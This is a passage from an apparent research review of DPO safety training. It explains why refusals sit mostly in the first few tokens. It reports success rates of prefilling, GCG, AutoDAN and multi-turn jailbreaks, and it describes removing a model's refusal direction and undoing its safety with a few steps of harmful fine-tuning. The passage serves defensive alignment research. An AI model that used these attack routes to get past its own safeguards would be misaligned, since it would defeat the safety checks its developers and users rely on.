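Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only neurons of the type in the top row. Patching that whole group produces 41 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 but only 3 per cent in Llama. Patching all four groups reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

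That success partly reflects how the researchers chose the four groups, which included neurons that had moved away from toxicity but not those that had moved towards it. A second test avoids this problem because it uses no information from the DPO model. The researchers changed the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. These small changes reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well.

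The later study corrects the claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons, but it does not overturn the finding that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the toxic vectors in place. The study also relies on a single toxicity direction. When the team tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

Neither study compares DPO with another training method. Yang, Sondej and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF may also work through small, distributed shifts, so light fine-tuning in general may behave this way. The experiments concern offensive language in models that continue text, and refusing a dangerous request may work differently.

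### Safety in the first few tokens

A refusal is usually recognisable from its first words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7 per cent of its responses with "I am unable".

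Much of a model's safety comes from these openings. When researchers made base models, which had no safety training, start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed on normal tests just by making such openings likely.

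Qi and colleagues tested whether the chat models had taken this shortcut by measuring the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. A model aligned this way has little tendency to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. In prefilling attacks, where the model has to continue such an answer, the success rate rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the harmful opening got longer.

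The model may still recognise the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal states separate harmful from harmless text more clearly as a response goes on. The separation is strong when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, but much weaker at the answer's own tokens. Shallow safety therefore seems to result more from models not acting on the harm they detect than from not detecting it.

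### How far the DPO loss is responsible

Qi and colleagues' explanation applies to safety training in general. In supervised fine-tuning, people write responses that refuse from the first words, because it would be odd to give half a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

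DPO differs because its pairs can contain complete harmful answers. The update lowers the probability of every token in such an answer, including the late ones. But the refusal in the pair always follows the prompt directly, so DPO also doesn't teach the model to switch to a refusal once it has started a harmful answer.

The loss also adds up log probabilities over all tokens, so a large change at one token counts as much as small changes at many. This allows shallow training but does not require it. Suppose the refusal and the harmful answer start with different words, each with a probability of 0.5. If training moves these to 0.999 and 0.001, the log-probability gap widens by 6.9 at that token alone. With β = 0.5, the weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.03, so the rest of either response gets little further push. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.33, and the later tokens still get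 a substantial push.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B with DPO (β = 0.5) and found that it mostly changed the first few tokens. After a harmful opening, DPO made refusal tokens less likely than in the original model. Supervised fine-tuning changed later tokens more evenly, but its data included refusals that followed harmful openings, so the difference isn't due to the loss alone.

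The DPO loss can also produce deeper changes when developers organise training differently. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safeguards had been removed, so any safety after training came from DPO. They sorted the pairs by difficulty, counting a pair as easy if the model's own answer to the prompt resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. They then trained each model in three stages, from easy to hard, using the model from the end of each stage as the reference model for the next.

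The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks was 16.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary DPO, and the harmful response rate on unfamiliar safety prompts was 13.6 points lower. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero. Kumar and colleagues report that safety now extended beyond the first few tokens. The order of the pairs may not explain all of the improvement, because each new reference model resets the weight on every pair to 0.5, so training can move the model much further from the original. The final gap between safe and unsafe responses was about 2.5 times as large as with ordinary DPO.

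### Training the model to recover

Zhao, Cai and colleagues trace two weaknesses to the gradient of the DPO loss. Once the gap has widened by C, the weight σ(−u) is at most roughly exp(−βC), so training does little more to raise the refusal's probability, even if it is still low. DPO also has no term that controls responses outside the pair, so their logits may rise and reduce the refusal's probability.

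Their alternative, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), separates the two goals:

L = −log π_θ(y+ | x, first k tokens of y−) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log(π_θ(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x)) )

The first term trains the model to refuse after a random number of tokens from a harmful answer. The second, known as negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. Its effect weakens as the harmful answer becomes less likely and, with β = 0.5, falls to 6 per cent of its starting strength once the answer is a thousand times less likely. The refusal term has its own constant weight, so it stays active until the refusal is nearly certain.

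The DOOR loss can distinguish models that the DPO loss cannot. In the earlier example with refusal A, refusal B and a harmful answer, the refusing and harmful models both have a DPO loss of 0.17 when β is 0.5. Without a harmful opening, the DOOR loss is 0.95 for the refusing model and 3.22 for the harmful one.

A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". It sets each token's weight by comparing the token's probability under a safer model, such as one trained with DPO, with its probability under the reference model. In the main experiments, a token 32 times as likely under the safer model as under the reference model got twice the weight of a token equally likely under both. All the methods also included training on harmless examples to preserve general ability.

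The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. GCG and AutoDAN are automated jailbreaks, and the multi-turn attack spreads over a conversation.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
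| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

DPO more than halved the success rate of prefilling and GCG attacks. It trails DOOR most clearly on prefilling, which resembles the harmful openings in DOOR's training data. Fine-tuning on such data without DOOR's second term closed most of that gap, and DPO resisted prefilling better when its own data included harmful openings. The second term appears to help more against GCG and AutoDAN, where fine-tuning did no better than DPO.

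No method greatly reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Llama. On Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR reduced it from 55.4 to 34.7 per cent, while DPO reduced it to 44.6 per cent and DOOR only to 52.5 per cent.

DPO also lowered Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 53.6 to 47.8 per cent, while DOOR and W-DOOR kept it above 50. Llama's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 40.9 per cent to 45.6 per cent with DPO and 44.0 per cent with W-DOOR, but hardly changed with DOOR. Zhao, Cai and colleagues treat these as unnecessary refusals. The rates are surprisingly high for harmless prompts alone, so they may include justified refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

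### Selective geometry control

Balanced DPO and DOOR change the loss to make models harder to jailbreak. ShaPO, which Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) present in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, mainly changes how training minimises the loss. It is a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which aims to keep the loss low when the model's parameters change a little. Luo and colleagues also applied sharpness-aware minimisation to DPO.

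Luo and colleagues shifted only the output layer before calculating each gradient, whereas ShaPO shifts the parameters that seem most relevant to safety:

minimise over θ: the largest value of L(θ + ε), where ε changes only the selected parameters and ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The researchers trained a linear probe to separate safe from unsafe responses and selected the 1 per cent of value vectors most closely aligned with it. In their tests, disturbing fewer than 0.5 per cent of neurons accounted for over 80 per cent of the worst-case rise in the loss.

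This concentration is compatible with the finding that DPO reduces toxicity through shifts in nearly all neurons, because the two studies measured different things. Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured where DPO's changes occur, while Yang, Tao and colleagues measured where a deliberate disturbance would do the most damage. Training could spread its effect across a whole network that still has a few especially sensitive points.

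After training on 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 22.9 per cent of prompts with DPO and 1.4 per cent with ShaPO. These figures are averages across four other safety benchmarks and two judges. However, Dr.DPO, an existing variant of DPO designed for unreliable labels, reached 2.1 per cent.

The benefit is much smaller with the ordinary DPO loss. Selective control lowered one judge's average across the four benchmarks from 28.8 to 26.3 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent when the method shifted all parameters and 28.6 per cent when it shifted random ones. On prompts like those in training, selective control scored slightly worse than DPO with the same judge.

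Another version of ShaPO replaces the fixed labels with scores from a reward model. A comparison by the same judge separates the contributions:

| Base loss | Alone | With reward model | With reward model and selective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.8% | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.3% |

Selective control helped in both rows, but only by about one percentage point, while switching from DPO to Dr.DPO made by far the largest difference. Faulty labels could explain Dr.DPO's larger effect. When Kumar and colleagues had a language model check their own PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, it classified 82.2 per cent of the preferred responses as unsafe. If the smaller version of the dataset has similar faults, a loss that copes with unreliable labels has a large advantage. Wang and colleagues' comparison of data sources also suggests that data can matter more than refinements to the optimiser.

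ShaPO increased training time for Llama-3-8B from 46 minutes to 89, or to 99 with the reward model. These safety scores don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests.

### One direction that attackers can suppress

Evidence from chat models points to another weakness, not specific to DPO. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, studied the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful prompts that it refuses and on harmless prompts. Removing this direction sharply increased attack success in all four models they tested. Six jailbreaks also weakened the direction, by up to 83 per cent.

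A refusal can depend on one direction in the residual stream even if thousands of neurons contribute to it. Each neuron can add a small amount in that direction, and an attacker can cancel the sum without finding the individual neurons.

Coalson and Hong propose building several independent refusal mechanisms. They find a refusal direction, remove it from the model's internal states, and train the model to refuse without it. They then repeat the process with the next direction, each time removing all the directions found so far. Across six jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time on average, and the models still complied with an average of 88.5 per cent of harmless prompts. Their method trains on refusals and harmless answers separately, without preference pairs, so these results don't show how a DPO model would respond to the same treatment.

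### Safety after later fine-tuning

Anyone who can continue a model's training can quickly undo its safety. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two gradient steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, where its safety training had been concentrated.

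Qi and colleagues therefore tested a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the first tokens, and found that it helped safety persist through fine-tuning. This protects a model only if the person fine-tuning it uses that loss. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could require it, but nobody can force people who have downloaded the weights to use it. Qi and colleagues also recommend training models to recover from harmful openings, as DOOR later did, and found that this improved resistance to several attacks that manipulate prompts or sampling. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Mittal, one of the researchers, calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

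Meta trained Llama-2-Chat with RLHF, so the fine-tuning result doesn't show that DPO makes safety unusually fragile. Lee and colleagues came closer to testing DPO when they restored toxic behaviour in a model whose only safety training was DPO. To find out whether DPO is easier to undo than other methods, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data with each method and count how many steps of harmful fine-tuning each version withstands.
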